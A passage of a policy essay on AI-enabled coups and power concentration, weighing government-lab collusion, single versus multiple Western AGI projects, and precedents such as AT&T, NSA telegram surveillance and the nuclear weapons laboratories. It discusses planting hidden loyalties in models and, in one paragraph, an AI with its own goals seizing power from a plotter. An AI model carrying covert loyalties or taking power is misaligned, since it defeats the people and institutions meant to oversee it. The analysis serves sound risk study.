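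A lab can get exclusive access to a model by delaying its release and using it internally. A government normally can't get exclusive access unless it builds its own model or gets a lab to withhold one from everyone else. In June 2026 the government showed that it could order a lab to cut off some users.

| Step | What a government could do alone | What a lab could do alone | Does it help to have several labs? |
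|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people with obedient AI | Adapt an open model or one it already holds, though it may not be the best available | Very little, since it has no soldiers or officials to replace | No, a willing supplier is easier to find |
| Plant hidden loyalties | Train them into a model it controls | Train them into the models it sells | Partly, because each lab supplies fewer systems, but more insiders have the chance |
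| Keep the best AI exclusive | Little, unless it builds its own | Delay a release and use the model internally | Yes, if the others are close behind |

The danger is greatest if a government and a lab work together, since each has what the other lacks. The lab has the most capable models and the people who understand them. The government has legal authority, police and an army, and it can keep the arrangement secret. Contractors never had this much to offer, because their weapons couldn't replace the people who might refuse an illegal order.

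### Are several labs safer than one?

Whether having more labs makes a plot harder depends on whether the plot needs every lab to go along or only one. Suppose each of four labs independently has a 50 percent chance of going along. If any lab can stop the plot by exposing it, the plot survives only if all four stay silent, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single lab. But if the plotters need only one willing supplier, they have a 94 percent chance of finding one among four labs.

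The labs' decisions may also not be independent. They share suppliers and customers, and all have seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused the DoD's terms. If fear of the same punishment led all four to the same choice, they would be no better a check than one lab. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends competing public, private and open-source models, along with independent oversight bodies that can compel testimony. The operators of public and private models answer to different people, so they are less likely to fail in the same way than four companies with the same customers.

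The most detailed case for several labs is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Some proposals would combine all Western development of it into one project. Forethought's "current best guess" is that this would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power in three ways:

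- No other Western lab would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- The project and the government would become less independent of each other. There is only one president, who can be much more closely involved with one project than with five.

A single project could have rules against all this, such as a ban on political lobbying or a duty to let private companies sell its models. But Forethought points out that these rules would be a matter of policy, and so easier to reverse than competition, which companies must respond to if they want to survive.

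There are also good arguments for a single project. Competing labs may neglect safety to stay ahead, and a single project might more easily protect its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a partnership between allied governments and private companies, partly for its better security and greater legitimacy. It admits that this would reduce the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one."

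Forethought answers that regulation could limit the race between Western labs, and that the government could help several labs with security. A single project might also prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the weights. These claims are uncertain, and Forethought calls the piece a rough research note. Its conclusion depends partly on its view that the chance of AI escaping human control is below 10 percent. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher could accept the rest of the reasoning and still prefer one careful project.

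Forethought also mentions defense contracting as a way for the government to be heavily involved in AI without combining the labs. A few contractors would leave power less concentrated than a single state-backed project would, so on this view the outcome that critics of the defense industry fear is one of the safer options.

Competition may also end. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers outcomes that range from competitors catching up quickly to the first successful project becoming, in effect, a world government. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Forethought's earlier note suggests requiring the leading company to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. That would limit the lead without mergers, but the government would have to enforce the rule against a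 company it might prefer as a partner.

### Why the coup scenarios may be wrong

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and coups have almost never succeeded in rich, long-established democracies. Davidson and colleagues would reply that plotters in the past needed other people's help. That is fair, but their argument then depends on AI that can replace most soldiers, police and officials. A government could automate much of its work and still be far from that point.

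*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts it should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. For the coup argument, those corrections would be leaks, rival labs, courts and elections.

Leaks are a serious obstacle for plotters. Labs employ thousands of people, many of whom could easily get jobs elsewhere, and OpenAI's staff objected loudly over something as minor as a political donation. Building a hidden loyalty into a model would require fewer people than a conventional coup, but they would still need to keep the secret through training, testing and use. Leaks would become less likely if AI took over much of the labs' research, because fewer people would understand how the models were made.

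Courts and elections still work. A judge quickly blocked much of the government's action against Anthropic, and several candidates backed by AI money lost in November. But courts need officials to enforce their rulings, and elections need officials to count the votes and losers to leave office. Both checks would weaken as AI replaced the people in government who follow these rules. The best protection may be to keep people in the jobs where a refusal can stop an illegal order, even after AI could do those jobs more cheaply.

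A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who used AI to seize power couldn't easily use people to control the AI as well, so a system with its own goals could take power instead. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would be even more dangerous.

The checks could also weaken gradually, without a coup. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will grow in political and economic power, lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own models to influence public opinion. It cites one case where an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. One case is little evidence of a pattern, and the 2026 elections suggest that voters are hard to win over. Still, a government and a few labs that both benefited from weak oversight could weaken the checks without breaking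 the law.

### Two other precedents

The defense industry is a poor guide to companies that sell a general service to the public, which are more like the old telephone monopoly. It is also a poor guide to research that the government wants to control completely, which is more like the work of the nuclear weapons laboratories.

| | Defense primes | Bell System | Nuclear weapons laboratories | AI labs |
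|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of income | Mostly government, at the most dependent primes | The public | Government | Businesses and the public |
| Use of the product | Narrow | General | Narrow | General |
| Who controls it day to day | The military | The company | The government | The lab or its customer |
| Competition | A few rivals | Almost none in most places | Two rival design laboratories | Several rivals |

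The *Bell System* was AT&T and its local telephone companies, which served about four-fifths of the country's telephones for most of the twentieth century. AT&T earned most of its money from the public but had a close relationship with the government. The DoD sided with AT&T against antitrust lawyers in the 1950s and again in 1981, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the government to drop its 1974 suit to break up the company. The Justice Department continued the suit, and AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984.

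AT&T's history shows that a company can be important to the military without depending on military contracts, and that a determined government can still restrain it. Regulators controlled AT&T's prices. A 1956 settlement kept the company out of most unregulated businesses, including selling computers, and made it license most of its existing patents for free. Konwinski compares today's leading labs to the telecommunications and computing companies that would have preferred a closed internet, and credits the internet's openness to choices by people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee. The limits on AT&T probably also helped keep the internet open.

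Communications companies also provide the best precedent for how AI firms might affect citizens' rights. They helped the government surveil Americans without a coup or disloyal technology. From 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies gave the National Security Agency and its predecessors copies of Americans' international telegrams without warrants. Congress eventually checked the practice, exposing the program after 30 years and passing a law in 1978 to restrict such surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, AT&T and other companies helped the agency with new surveillance, and this time Congress sided with the companies, protecting them in 2008 from lawsuits over it.

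AI could make this kind of cooperation more harmful. The agency's analysts could read only a fraction of the telegrams, while a model could read all of them and pick out the people who criticized the government. Price regulation would be harder to copy, because telephone calls stayed much the same for decades and AI models change every few months.

At the nuclear weapons laboratories, the government owns the buildings and the weapons and hires an outside organization to run the work. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 to 2006. AT&T ran Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, without a profit from 1949 to 1993, when Martin Marietta took over. A laboratory that designs a warhead has no say in its use, because only the president can order a launch.

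The US government founded Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos in designing nuclear weapons, and scientists at each laboratory have checked the other's designs. A state AI project could also keep rival teams. They would give the government competing technical advice, but they would be a weak check on the government itself, since it would own them all.

The laboratories still influenced policy. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and his counterpart at Livermore met President Carter in 1978 to argue against a complete ban on nuclear tests. Agnew later claimed they had changed Carter's mind, though he may have exaggerated, since other officials also opposed the ban. This is the kind of influence Eisenhower had in mind when he warned about a scientific elite. The president depended on the laboratories to tell him whether the weapons would work without tests, and few outsiders had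 the knowledge or clearance to contradict them.

AI differs most from nuclear weapons in where the money and knowledge come from. In 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of the material for bombs, before a private market for it existed. To run AI this way, the government would have to take over companies with millions of customers and stop them from selling their best models. This would give it far more secure control of those models, but the labs would lose the private income that let Anthropic refuse the DoD's terms.
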